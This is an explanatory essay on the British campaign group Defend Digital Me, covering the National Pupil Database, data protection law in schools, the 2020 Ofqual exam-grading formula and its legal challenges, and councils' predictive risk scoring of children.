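# Defend Digital Me on algorithms and AI in schools, including the 2020 exam grades

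## Who Defend Digital Me is and what it wants changed in the law

Defend Digital Me is a small British campaign group that works on children's privacy and digital rights in state education, mostly in England. Jen Persson founded and directs it. The group complains that schools, councils and the Department for Education (DfE) gather far more data about pupils than families realise. Software then uses that data to grade, rank, monitor and teach children, under rules the group thinks are too weak to protect them. The best-known case came in summer 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades after the pandemic had stopped the exams. The group asks much the same questions about any such system: whether there was a legal ground for using the data, whether families could see what happened to it, and whether they could get mistakes corrected.

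Defend Digital Me was founded in 2016, according to the biographical note to Persson's *Building a rights-respecting environment in state education*, but GDPR Report's *The UK's Department for Education failed to protect children's data* (2020) dates the first legal complaint to 2015. The campaign probably began before the organisation was founded. Its members describe themselves as teachers and parents, and in 2020 they named the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, which pays for political campaigning, as their funder. Older publications spell the name as one word, defenddigitalme.

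The group writes long research reports, complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator that enforces data protection law, and briefs MPs and peers on data bills. It also commissions polls. In February 2018 the polling firm Survation surveyed 1,004 parents of state-school children in England for the group. The Register reported from the launch in Parliament, in *Privacy folk raise alarm over schools snooping on kids' online habits* (2018), that only half felt they had enough control over their child's digital footprint.

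### The National Pupil Database

Much of the group's early work concerned the National Pupil Database, the DfE's store of named records on people who have been in state education in England. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database*, which the group helped to make, describes how a record builds up. Parents fill in admissions forms. The school gives the child a unique pupil number, and staff add attendance, special needs, behaviour and test results to the school's information system. The school sends some of this to the DfE in a regular census, and the DfE holds it with the results of every statutory test the child takes. The DfE has collected named records since 2002 and keeps them indefinitely.

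So the database grows as the people in it get older. The group counted over 21 million named records in 2020, and its 2025 figures range from 23 to 25 million. On Plutopia's podcast page *Jen Persson*, Persson says the database covers about a third of the UK population. She calls it a de facto national identity register because other departments and the police have begun to use it to find people.

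A change in the law in 2012 and 2013 let the DfE release pupil data to outside bodies for the purpose of promoting children's education or well-being. defenddigitalme's *The State of Data 2020* (2020), the group's main statement of its case, counts more than 1,600 releases since then. Recipients have included academics, charities, think tanks and journalists. The Home Office had also matched 1,545 children's records for immigration purposes by 2020, and in 2019 the DfE let a criminal investigation use the records of 2,136 children.

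The Schools Week reporter Freddie Whittaker, in *DfE faces legal challenge over how it handles pupil data*, describes the extracts of pupil data that the department releases as anonymised, but Defend Digital Me says they are identifying, pupil-level records. The security researchers who wrote Light Blue Touchpaper's *Failure to protect* agree with the group about at least one release, writing that the Daily Telegraph received fully identified pupil information. They also credit the group with uncovering such uses through detective work.

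Defend Digital Me's campaign about algorithms began with the National Pupil Database because predictions about children require past records of children, and officials had already shown they were willing to reuse this very large collection. *The State of Data 2020* gives an example from 2013, when researchers used data from the database to build a model predicting which London pupils their schools would exclude, and ran a trial of a 12-week programme with roughly 800 children in 40 schools. Staff on the programme reported that some schools had told pupils they were there because they were the "worst kids". Companies also obtain pupil data from the DfE, turn them into individual profiles and targets, and sell those back to the schools whose staff entered the data. If a teacher wrongly guessed a child's ethnicity at age five, the error can pass from the school to the DfE, to a company and back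 to the school, and the family have little chance of catching it because they never see the national record.

The group also objects to systems that do not use the National Pupil Database. Much classroom software gathers its own data from what pupils click and type. For those products, the database matters more as a precedent, because schools collected its data for one purpose and others used it for several more.

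Most parents in the 2018 poll did not know that the database existed, and 69 per cent said that nobody had informed them that the DfE might give children's data to third parties. A campaign group paid for the poll, which measured what parents remembered and not what schools had sent home. But the ICO separately concluded that many parents and pupils did not know about the school census, or did not know which questions they could leave blank.

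The ICO then carried out a compulsory audit of the DfE and published a summary in October 2020. It found that the department was not giving priority to data protection, and that this had "severely impacted" its ability to comply with the law. It made 139 recommendations, more than 60 per cent of them classed as urgent or high priority. According to FE News' *Department for Education handling of national pupil databases needs urgent change*, which carries the group's statement, the audit followed the group's complaint. Whittaker says more generally that complaints about the database prompted it. The DfE thanked the ICO and said it took the handling of personal data extremely seriously. More than two years later the department had not published the full audit, and the group sent it a letter before claim, the formal step before asking a court for judicial review. The department replied that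 it had no obligation to publish the audit but would do so once it had finished the work to the ICO's satisfaction.

### The legal terms

In 2020 the main data protection law was the GDPR, which had applied in the UK since 2018 and was kept after Brexit as the UK GDPR. It requires any use of personal data to have a lawful basis, which is a legal ground from a fixed list. A school must be able to name one even for taking the morning register.

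For most of what a state school does, the legal ground for using personal data is the public task, which means the school needs the data to carry out a function set out in law, such as teaching pupils and recording their progress. Consent is a separate ground, and is valid only if the person can refuse or later withdraw it without losing out. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, for example, requires parental consent for fingerprint readers in school canteens. In the Survation poll, 38 per cent of the parents who said their child's school used biometric technology said the school had offered them no choice.

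The public task comes with a right to object. A parent who is content for the school to know her child's ethnicity but does not want it in a national database can object to the transfer on grounds particular to her situation. The public body must weigh those grounds against its own and answer her. It may still refuse if it can show compelling reasons. The group treats the right as covering the school census and national tests as well as everyday apps.

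Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as when software works out a seating plan from pupils' behaviour scores. The GDPR permits profiling, within limits. But Article 22, as it stood in 2020, prohibited solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, if they had legal or similarly significant effects. There were exceptions if the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or a specific law authorised it with safeguards. Those safeguards included the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own side and to contest the result. The rule would plausibly apply if a program moved a pupil into a lower maths set, affecting which exam she could sit, and no teacher reviewed the move. It would not apply if a teacher considered the program's suggestion and made her own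 decision.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, is also important to the group. It says that such a measure "should not concern a child". Recitals guide how the law is read but are not binding, so this one supports the group's case without banning the measure for children.

### From consent to the case for new law

The group's central argument is that families cannot freely consent to apps using their data when school is compulsory. A child whose teacher sets homework on an app cannot realistically refuse, and neither can a parent who does not want the child to miss the lesson. defenddigitalme cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, for the principle that consent is not free when one side has much more power than the other. Many apps, especially AI products, still name consent in their terms and conditions as the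 legal basis for using data. The group argues that this consent is invalid, so the apps have no proper legal basis for using the data.

This first step seems to me the firmest in the argument, and the regulator has more or less conceded the facts behind it.

In 2026, the ICO wrote that children generally do not choose the technology their school uses and may have no practical way to opt out, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

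A school can avoid the difficulty by relying on public task instead of consent as its lawful basis. The Welsh Government took this approach in 2020, when it told schools to stop asking for consent to certain online learning services. In evidence to the Commons Education Committee that June, defenddigitalme listed this among the pandemic's failures and objected that Google could not rely on a public task. The objection is only partly right. A company that handles data strictly on the school's instructions can rely on the school's lawful basis. If it also uses the data for its own purposes, it needs its own lawful basis for that use, however the contract describes the company. Many products involve both kinds of use.

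Families have a right to object when their data is processed as a public task, but hardly anyone tells them so. defenddigitalme found that schools had no way to explain when the right applies, and families had no way to use it. The DfE's data protection toolkit for schools did not tell them to apply it to the census or to national tests. The ICO's audit also criticised the DfE for relying too heavily on the public task. For these families, either their consent does not count or they cannot lodge an objection, and the group concludes that data protection law alone is weak protection for children in compulsory education.

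The preceding steps alone don't support that conclusion. If schools ignore a right, the remedy may be enforcement rather than a new statute. Defend Digital Me made a similar argument when it opposed looser rules on data sharing in *Data Use and Access Bill, House of Commons Committee Stage* (2025). It blamed the supposed barriers to sharing on "poor understanding, poor training, and poor practice", which it said needed no change in the law. Its case for legislation is stronger where the present law gives families no right to enforce. For example, schools don't have to offer an equally good lesson to a child whose parents object to an app, and no one has to test whether a product teaches well before pupils use it.

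### What the group proposes

The main remedy in *The State of Data 2020* is an Education and Digital Rights Act. It would set standards for buying, testing and using technology in schools, deal with discrimination by algorithms, and govern companies' access to pupils' records, including what happens to those records when a foreign firm buys one of these companies.

Defend Digital Me wants a National Guardian for education and digital rights, with statutory powers, to oversee the system and act as an intermediary between families, schools, companies and government. The role is modelled on the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person whom each NHS body must have and who is responsible for the confidentiality of patients' information. Persson points out that schools handle similarly sensitive information about mental health and children at risk but have nobody in that role, and that school data protection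 officers tend to put the institution's interests first.

Under defenddigitalme's proposals, public authorities would have to carry out a child rights impact assessment before adopting any large or high-risk project that uses pupils' data. The GDPR already requires a data protection assessment for high-risk processing, but this one would also cover matters such as discrimination and a child's right to be heard. Authorities would publish a register of these projects, listing the companies involved and any bought-in data. For ordinary purchases, the group wants a shared pool of experts to check products so that each school doesn't have to do it alone. Dundee already keeps a list of approved and declined apps, and defenddigitalme told MPs that schools in England still used some of the apps Dundee had declined.

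The group's most concrete proposal is based on the United States, where a federal law, FERPA, governs education records and states add their own rules. As the group describes it, schools agree standard contracts with suppliers at the start of the year, and a company cannot change its terms mid-year without notice. Each year, families receive a list of the products their child will use. If they object to one, the school must provide an equal alternative, so that a child who does not use a maths quiz still learns the maths.

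This also explains why the group can say that consent fails in schools yet ask for an opt-in before anyone reuses National Pupil Database records commercially. A child loses no teaching if her parents refuse to share her record with a data company, and under the American model she would lose none if they turned down an app. The group's evidence that the model works is weaker. It cites the 125 student privacy laws that 40 states passed between 2013 and 2018, but their passage doesn't show that parents object or that schools provide a decent alternative when they do.

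Persson also helped the committee of Convention 108 draft its 2020 guidelines on children's data in education. The convention is the data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The UK is a party to the treaty, but Defend Digital Me said that by March 2025 the UK had not put the guidelines into domestic law or statutory guidance. Persson does not expect much from guidelines that nobody enforces.

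### Objections

One could reply that the law is adequate and the ICO is applying it. The regulator forced an audit on a government department. It then examined 28 education technology firms in 2024 and 2025, and the firms accepted 98 per cent of its 596 recommendations (*Edtech examined*, 2026). Its Children's code, a set of design standards for online services, already covers some school products. According to the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, the code applies to providers that go beyond the school's instructions. The suppliers' trade association told Schools Week that the auditors had found substantial evidence of good practice (*Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*).

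The group replies that all this came late and did not go far enough. The audit of the DfE came five years after the group's first complaint. In 2024 the ICO reprimanded an Essex school for unlawfully using facial recognition in its canteen but, according to the group, did not investigate the supplier. The report on the 28 firms names none of them, so schools "will be none the wiser" about which products had been breaking the law, Persson told Schools Week. Her criticism is fair, particularly as 70 per cent of the firms could not show that a school or child had agreed to their extra uses of the data. However, a regulator could name firms and pursue suppliers without waiting for an Education and Digital Rights Act.

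Schools have a more practical worry about time. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *The ICO sets its plans for next two years* describes a primary school's data protection officer who is also its business manager. If that person has to update registers and weigh objections, other work will go undone. Defend Digital Me replies that schools already carry the burden. One academy trust listed more than 85 outside organisations that handled its pupils' data, and no school office can investigate them all, so shared checks and standard contracts would reduce their work. The reply is convincing for those two proposals, but much less so for the equal alternative, which a teacher would have to prepare, or for objections that someone must consider one family at a time.

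Restricting access to pupil data could also harm research. Lesley Duff of the National Foundation for Educational Research told Whittaker that the data played a critical role in showing teachers what works. She also wanted access limited to accredited researchers trained to use the data securely, which is close to what Defend Digital Me asks for.

### What had changed by late 2026

None of the larger proposals had become law. There was no Education and Digital Rights Act, no National Guardian, and no general right in England to a yearly list of products with an equal alternative.

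Of the changes it wanted, the group had come closest to securing a code of practice for data in education, which peers first proposed with its support in 2017. A minister promised one in the House of Lords on 28 January 2025, during debate on what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The group shares credit for the promise with the children's charity 5Rights, whose *New UK data law* attributes it to years of advocacy by the charity and its allies. By mid-2026 the ICO was working with the government on a code covering children's information in digital systems at school, to be introduced through secondary legislation. It had not appeared by July, when the law firm Freeths titled its commentary on the audits *The ICO's EdTech audit: a warning shot before the rules are written*. Separate regulations, in force since 12 May 2026, require the ICO to write a code on AI and automated decisions,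 and Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* notes that it must cover children's data. Such codes explain how to follow the law but do not by themselves give pupils the new rights that the group wanted from an Act.

The gains on the National Pupil Database were smaller and more specific. In 2018 the government stopped collecting pupils' nationality and country of birth, after an outcry over plans to share the data with the Home Office. When the DfE decided to record pregnancy, mental health and young offending among the reasons for a pupil leaving mainstream school, Defend Digital Me complained. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Challenging Misuse of Children's Data in the UK*, it secured a promise that the new labels would not go to third parties, though the collection went ahead. People can now ask the DfE for their own record, but in March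 2025 Defend Digital Me said that the process was unsuitable for children, that families still had no way to object, and that nobody could find out which of more than 2,500 releases had included their data.

Meanwhile Parliament changed the general law in ways the group had opposed. The group had asked MPs to keep the old Article 22 prohibition, warning that the bill would limit its protection to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It also opposed a broader definition of research and looser rules on consent for scientific studies. The 2025 Act still changed the rules on automated decisions, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought its sections on research and on consent to scientific research into force on 5 February 2026.

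## The 2020 exam grading algorithm

The old prohibition on solely automated decisions came closest to a public test in August 2020, when Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a formula to set A-level grades. Pupils in England sit A-levels at about 18, and most university offers depend on the results. In March 2020 the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, consulted Ofqual about exams during the pandemic. Ofqual later told MPs that it had advised holding them with pupils sitting apart. Ministers instead cancelled the exams and told Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

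Each school or college (which exam boards call a "centre") then estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject had the exams taken place, known as the centre assessment grade, and ranked all its pupils taking that subject. The exam boards fed this information into Ofqual's standardisation model and issued A-level results on 13 August. About 39 per cent of grades in England were lower than the centre assessment grades: 35.6 per cent fell by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three. About 2 per cent went up.

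Students protested outside the DfE. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then suspended them the same day. FE News' *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020* (2020) reports that on 17 August Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced that everyone would get the higher of their centre assessment grade and their calculated grade. GCSE results came out on 20 August, so GCSE pupils never received the lowered grades. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned the following week, and the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

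### How the model set a grade

The model was a statistical formula, not machine learning. Ofqual (2020) wrote in its privacy impact statement that "no artificial intelligence is used". A person with the right data could have done the calculations on paper.

Ofqual first used each school's past results in a subject to calculate the percentage of pupils who had reached at least each grade. For A-levels, it used results from 2017 to 2019. For GCSEs, it used results from 2018 and 2019, or from 2019 alone where the course was newer.

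Ofqual then adjusted for prior attainment, because the 2020 pupils might be stronger or weaker than those of the previous few years. Prior attainment meant GCSE results for A-level pupils, and results in Key Stage 2 tests, taken at the end of primary school, for GCSE pupils. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by these earlier results and counted how many in each band went on to get each final grade. It used these counts to predict grades for a centre's past pupils and for its current pupils, then moved the centre's historical results up or down according to the difference between the two predictions.

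Ofqual published the calculation as:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- C is the percentage of the centre's past pupils who reached a given grade or better.
- p is the percentage of those past pupils whom the national table would have predicted to do so.
- q is the same prediction for this year's pupils.
- r is the proportion of pupils whom Ofqual could match to their earlier results, from 0 to 1.
- P is the percentage of this year's pupils who can have that grade or better.

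The boards repeated this for each grade, subject and centre. The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). If the matching fails completely, r is 0, so the adjustment disappears and this year's pupils get the same spread of grades as their predecessors. The formula does not include the centre assessment grade.

Teachers' rankings then decided who got which grade. Suppose that 20 pupils at a school take A-level history. In the past, 10 per cent of the school's candidates got an A and nobody got an A*. This year's group has better GCSEs, so q is 5 percentage points higher than p, and Ofqual has matched everyone, so r is 1. P is therefore 15 per cent, and the top three pupils get As. The fourth gets a B, even if her teacher gave her an A and could hardly separate her from the girl in third place. If gaps in the records had stopped Ofqual from matching anyone, P would have been 10 per cent, and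 the third pupil would have lost her A too.

These grades were still provisional. The boards gave each pupil a notional mark based on her rank within the grade, then set national grade boundaries so that the totals for the whole country resembled those of earlier years. A pupil close to a boundary could move up or down at this point.

If a centre had five or fewer pupils in a subject, the boards used the centre assessment grades. For groups of between five and 15 they combined those grades with the model's results, and for larger groups they relied on the model. This was sensible, because the results of three pupils last year are a poor guide to how the four taking the subject now will do. But teachers tend to grade generously, and pupils in small groups benefited. Their grades also counted towards the national totals, so the final step could lower everyone else's a little further.

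### What Defend Digital Me said

In June 2020, defenddigitalme asked MPs for standards against algorithmic discrimination, but the main text of its submission did not mention exam grading. It commented more fully that October in *The State of Data 2020*, writing that the awarding process had shown the potential for discrimination in both historical datasets and algorithmic decisions. It also wrote that people had suddenly seen that "a cap on aspiration was a political choice, not a reflection of ability", citing a Guardian column by Laura McInerney.

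The remark about a political choice is mostly right, since ministers chose to cancel the exams and to keep national results in line with earlier years. But ordinary years also have something like a national cap. Ofqual pointed out that exam boards normally set grade boundaries using predictions from prior attainment, together with examiners' judgement of the work. The cap on each school was new in 2020. It meant that the fourth-ranked history pupil, who in a normal year could have beaten her school's record by writing a better paper, could only have got her A by taking a classmate's place in the ranking.

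The group also objected to using Key Stage 2 results in GCSE grades. Those results are used to calculate Progress 8, the official measure of how much progress a secondary school's pupils make between primary school and GCSE. defenddigitalme argued that the tests exist to judge schools, that some primaries and parents coach children for them, and that reusing the scores would reinforce the distortion. This is a better objection to Progress 8 than to the standardisation model. If the local primaries coach every year group equally hard, p and q both rise and the difference between them hardly changes. Coaching would affect the model's results only if it had become more or less common between intakes.

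Defenddigitalme also criticised Ofqual for signing off its data protection impact assessment only the day before GCSE results came out, after it had withdrawn the calculated A-level grades. Such an assessment should come before the processing starts. A draft may have existed much earlier, but the sign-off came too late to prevent anything.

The group asked for an urgent independent assessment of any modelling for the 2021 grades, including a check for bias. It also wanted schools to be able to download a plain-English report for each pupil, showing the data and calculations behind her grade. In December 2021 it published a fuller case for these reports under the name Personal Exam Grade Explainer. Such reports would have been quite practical for a formula this simple. The fourth-ranked history pupil could have seen the 10 per cent, the 5-point adjustment, her rank and the cut-off after third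 place, and worked out whether to question the data or the ranking.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, was reviewing the affair, but defenddigitalme noted that it had no remit to regulate how public bodies use models in their operations. The group wanted that responsibility set out in law. It also asked for an independent check on the school inspectorate's reuse of historical data, and for a pause in league tables and the wider school accountability system from 2020 to 2025, arguing that the pandemic had made comparisons between schools misleading.

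There was no 2021 model to assess. Ministers cancelled exams again, and Williamson ruled out using algorithms, according to Research Live's *‘Don’t blame algorithms’ for exam issues, says professional IT body* (2021). BCS, the professional body in the headline, thought algorithms were the wrong thing to blame for 2020. The pause in league tables was much shorter than Defend Digital Me wanted. The government published no school-level results for 2021, but secondary school tables returned with the 2022 results.

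The group's demand for openness got some support from an unrelated case, in which Ofqual had refused a request for statistics on the adjustments to A-level grades. The ICO accepted in its *Decision notice* (2021) that disclosure might prejudice the conduct of public affairs, but ruled that the public interest favoured releasing the figures.

### Accuracy and bias

Ofqual tested 11 candidate models by checking how well each reproduced grades that pupils had already received in real exams. The chosen model often got individual grades wrong. Huy Duong, in *How bad were Ofqual’s grades*, written for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), puts the error rates at around 35 per cent for A-level biology and 50 per cent for A-level French. At GCSE, they were around 25 per cent for maths and 45 per cent for history.

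Even these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of their actual exam marks instead. In Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* (2020), George Constantinides of Imperial College London said that this made the model look more accurate than it was. Tom Fincham Haines of the University of Bath said that Ofqual had chosen the algorithm that was best at cheating. In real use, any mistakes in the teachers' rankings would have added to the errors found in the test.

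Exam grades are not perfectly reliable either. HEPI's *CAGs rule OK* (2020) argues from Ofqual's own research that about one exam grade in four is wrong, and criticises Ofqual for testing its models against a faulty benchmark. Duong reports that a 2018 grade had a 96 per cent chance of being right in maths but only 61 per cent in English language. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the exam grades. That is little comfort to pupils, who can ask for a review of the marking when they have sat an exam but had no script to review in 2020.

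Constantinides also thought that the adjustment for prior attainment would penalise schools that were good at narrowing gaps. At such a school, pupils with weak GCSEs do nearly as well at A-level as those with strong ones. If a weaker group arrives, the formula lowers its expected grades by as much as at an average school, even though this school would probably have helped the pupils catch up.

Haines found that a downward adjustment could produce failures at schools that previously had none. For example, if every past pupil passed but the adjustment for this year's group is minus 3 percentage points, 97 per cent can pass. In a group of 40, that is 38.8 pupils, which the model rounds up to 39, so the lowest-ranked pupil gets a U (ungraded).

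The advantage for small groups is the clearest case of unequal treatment. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and in Ofqual's results-day figures their share of A and A* grades rose 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with about 2 points at comprehensives, the state schools that do not select by ability. Constantinides thought it unfair to grade some pupils by rank order and exempt others. Two pupils with the same ability and equally generous teachers could get different grades because one was in a class of four and the other in a class of 25.

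Ofqual nevertheless found no evidence that either the calculated or the final grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged pupils or those with protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. Its pupil-level analysis, published later in 2020, compared the gaps between groups, such as pupils from richer and poorer homes, with the gaps in earlier years. The analysis allowed for pupils' other characteristics.

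That counts against the claim that the model marked down poor or ethnic minority pupils as a group, but it doesn't show that the model was fair to individuals. The average gap between rich and poor pupils can stay the same even if an exceptional pupil at a weak school loses her A. Comparing 2020 with earlier years also wouldn't show whether the gaps in those earlier years were fair, and the model used those years' results as its starting point. The evidence therefore supports little more than Defend Digital Me's wording, "the potential for discrimination".

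Using teachers' grades also caused problems. When every pupil was given the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, the share of A-level entries at A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Ofqual had argued that some centres would grade severely and others generously, which would be unfair without a common standard. The final arrangement didn't solve this, because pupils with generous teachers gained the most, while those with strict teachers got more than their teacher's grade only if the model had calculated a higher one.

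Some of these arguments would have been easier to settle before results day. The Royal Statistical Society offered independent experts to help Ofqual, but according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, Ofqual demanded a five-year non-disclosure agreement. Ofqual had consulted on the model's aims and principles and published explanations of it, but did not publish the full details until A-level results day. This is good evidence for Defend Digital Me's view that such models need independent checking before anyone receives a grade.

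### Was it a solely automated decision?

Defend Digital Me did not bring the legal challenges. The best known came from Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old A-level student in Ealing, with the digital rights organisation Foxglove. Foxglove says it sent his legal letter on 12 August, the day before the results, in a press release reproduced in Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams* (2020). *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*, from his barrister's chambers, Monckton Chambers, gives the date as 14 August. His lawyers argued that the model graded schools instead of students, went against Ofqual's statutory objectives and produced irrational and arbitrary results. Foxglove also alleged possible breaches of data protection law. ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* reported that at least three challenges were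 expected. Ofqual withdrew the grades before a court could rule on any of them.

Lawful basis was probably the easiest question for Ofqual. It relied on its statutory functions, which amounts to the public task, although its privacy statement cites the wrong article of the GDPR. The harder question was whether the grades were solely automated decisions under Article 22. Ofqual maintained that they were not, because teachers had supplied the grades and rankings, the model never changed the rank order, and responsible officers at the exam boards reviewed the outcomes and could refuse to sign them off. It also said that it was profiling centres, not individual candidates.

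*A forgotten right gets into action in UK A Level controversy*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes the opposing argument that a computer algorithm produced students' grades, which significantly affected their lives. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the amount of human involvement, through teachers, exam boards and the appeals process, could decide the matter.

For pupils in large groups, the argument against Ofqual looks stronger. The history teacher ranks her pupil fourth and gives her an A, but the formula allows only three As, so the pupil gets a B. The teacher never agreed to the B, and the exam board's staff were checking whole subjects and unusual results. People provided the information and signed off the totals, but nobody had to consider whether this pupil deserved an A. Ofqual has a better case for very small groups, where the teacher's grade stood.

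Computer Weekly's *ICO acknowledges GDPR concerns over A-level results scandal* reported that the ICO was monitoring the situation. The ICO's statement noted the strict limits on solely automated decisions and repeated Ofqual's assurance that people were involved, without saying whether the ICO agreed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya remarks in *Potential data protection challenges to A Level results* that the ICO also left out the right to object. Separately from Article 22, the firm argued that personal data must be accurate and processed fairly. Norway's data protection authority had recently said it intended to order the International Baccalaureate, which had also cancelled its exams, to redo its grades because they did not reflect students' individual academic level.

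Even if Article 22 applied, the model might still have been lawful, because the article had an exception for decisions authorised by law. But under the Data Protection Act 2018, Ofqual or the boards would have had to tell pupils that the decision was automated, and pupils would then have had a month to ask for someone to reconsider it.

Pupils could not appeal against their grades themselves; only their school could. On 6 August Ofqual added that a school could appeal if, for example, it had expected very different results that year because of its pupils' abilities. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) called for a broader right to appeal against an unfair grade. Defend Digital Me overstated the problem in its 2025 briefing when it said that those affected had "no agency or routes for remedy or redress once it happened", since schools could appeal and the government gave way within days. But the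 remedy that worked was public protest, which is little help to a pupil who gets an unfair grade in a year without widespread protest.

### What the 2025 Act would change

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with a narrower one, which still has exceptions. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Data Use and Access Bill 2024* (2024), the new rule prohibits significant, solely automated decisions only when they use sensitive ("special category") data. An organisation can fully automate decisions that use other personal data if it tells the person and offers much the same safeguards as the old exceptions required.

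Defend Digital Me used the 2020 grades as one of its main examples against this change, but its briefing wrongly said that the bill provided safeguards only where sensitive data was used. The new Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, but Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* describes a separate Article 22C, which sets out safeguards wherever the law permits solely automated decisions. Public Law Project, a legal charity, still opposed the change and thought the bill risked missing a chance to make those safeguards clearer and better.

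A repeat of the 2020 model would probably fall outside the new prohibition, because the formula used schools' past results and pupils' earlier attainment, and Ofqual used health and ethnicity data only to test for bias. Ofqual could therefore admit that the grades were automated without needing one of the old exceptions. It would have to offer the safeguards to every affected pupil, so the fourth-ranked history student could ask for a person to review her B.

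If Ofqual again said that teachers and exam boards were meaningfully involved, she would not get those safeguards and would have to argue the same point as in 2020. The Act's wording may help her a little, because the test is whether there was meaningful human involvement in taking the decision itself, and her teacher only supplied a ranking beforehand. But the Act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government that wanted to use such a model again could propose that a teacher's ranking was enough.

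## Risk scores and online monitoring of pupils

Some English councils have used pupils' records to predict which children will come to harm, without telling the families. Many schools also run software that scans what pupils type and reports anything worrying. Defend Digital Me objected to both practices in its June 2020 evidence to MPs and in *The State of Data 2020* that October.

### How a council ranks families

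Predictive risk scoring uses linked records to rank children or families by their estimated chance of a future harm or problem. One of the better-documented examples is the Early Help Profiling System, built by a company called Xantura, which the London borough of Hackney tried until 2019. "Early help" is support for families whose problems are not yet serious enough for a social worker to step in. According to Children & Young People Now's *Early Help Profiling System*, Southwark and Thurrock also tried the system, with support from a programme run by the professional services firm EY and London Councils, which represents the boroughs.

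The software first had to match each child's records across databases, because each service kept its own. According to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019), the alerts drew on truancy, school exclusions, earlier referrals to social care, youth offending, domestic abuse and antisocial behaviour. The system also held data on whether a family received benefits. A model based on past local cases then estimated which children were most at risk of neglect or abuse. Names stayed hidden until a family's risk passed a set threshold, when a professional could see who they were, read a summary of what had happened to them, and consider whether to offer help.

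For example, a boy may have started missing school and been excluded for two days, and the police may have twice visited his home because of domestic abuse. His absences alone might not worry his teachers much, but the model could rank his family high enough for an alert even if nobody at the school, the council or the police knew all three facts.

Hackney paid Xantura £361,400 over four years, including £91,400 from the London Councils programme. The system identified seven children, previously unknown to the council, who might have benefited from early help. That is more than £50,000 per child, although the spending also went towards testing whether the idea worked. The council said that the alerts ran alongside its usual work and did not prompt any action. It ended the pilot because there was less data than expected and the quality varied.

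*Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics*, by Gillies, Gardner and colleagues, reports that Southwark also gave up its Xantura system and that a council document described the system's accuracy as poor. Such failures are fairly common. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* counts 61 times that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled or paused automated decision systems.

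Hackney still had good reason to try. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, described the theory that helping a family early may stop its problems from becoming bad enough for a child to go into care. Care is expensive as well as distressing. Inquiries into the deaths of children such as Victoria Climbié, who was killed in London in 2000, had also found that several agencies each knew something was wrong but failed to combine their information.

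### How often the flags are wrong

Serious harm to children is rare, so it is hard to predict without many false alarms. Suppose a council scores 1,000 children, of whom 20 are at risk. Its tool finds 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. The tool catches 80 per cent of the children at risk and correctly clears 90 per cent of the rest, yet 98 of its 114 flags, or 86 per cent, are wrong. The council could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the tool would then miss more than the four at-risk children it already misses.

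What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, tested models on real records from four councils and published the results in September 2020. Practitioners at each council chose two outcomes to predict, according to Children & Young People Now's *Machine learning in children's services*. All eight concerned a social worker's decision about whether to intervene. One model, for example, was meant to predict whether a child would be on a child protection plan, or have reached a more serious stage, within six months of someone contacting social services.

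The researchers used three to seven years of data and built four versions of each model to test whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and how well a model did when it could learn only from earlier cases, as it would have to in real use. They decided in advance that a model would succeed if at least 65 per cent of its flags were right, a lower threshold than they would recommend for a working system.

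None of the models succeeded. On average, they missed four out of every five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, as Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports. Adding the text helped some models and made others worse. At those rates, the invented council's tool would flag ten children, four of them correctly, and miss the other 16 at risk. The comparison is rough because the children in the trial were already known to social services. To reach the 65 per cent bar while still finding 16 of the 20 children at risk, the tool could wrongly flag no more than eight of the other 980.

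Michael Sanders, who ran What Works and co-wrote the study, had found in earlier research in one borough that text helped a lot. He now said that anyone who thought such tools worked should publish the evidence. The Association of Directors of Children's Services pointed out in its *Comment* that the study had not examined whether machine learning could ever work in social care. That is fair, and models have improved greatly since 2020. But a better model can't supply records that a council doesn't have, and missing and unreliable data were Hackney's main problem.

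The 65 per cent bar also doesn't show whether social workers do better by themselves. They raise many false alarms too. The number of formal investigations that find no harm has tripled, according to research cited in *Red flags! Parents’ Perspectives on data led policy and practice*. A tool that is often wrong could still be useful if it were wrong less often than the people it advised, and if a wrong flag only took up ten minutes of a social worker's time. But in a poll of 129 social workers for the What Works study, only 26 per cent supported the most popular use, finding families for early help, and 34 per cent thought that nobody should use predictive tools in social work at all.

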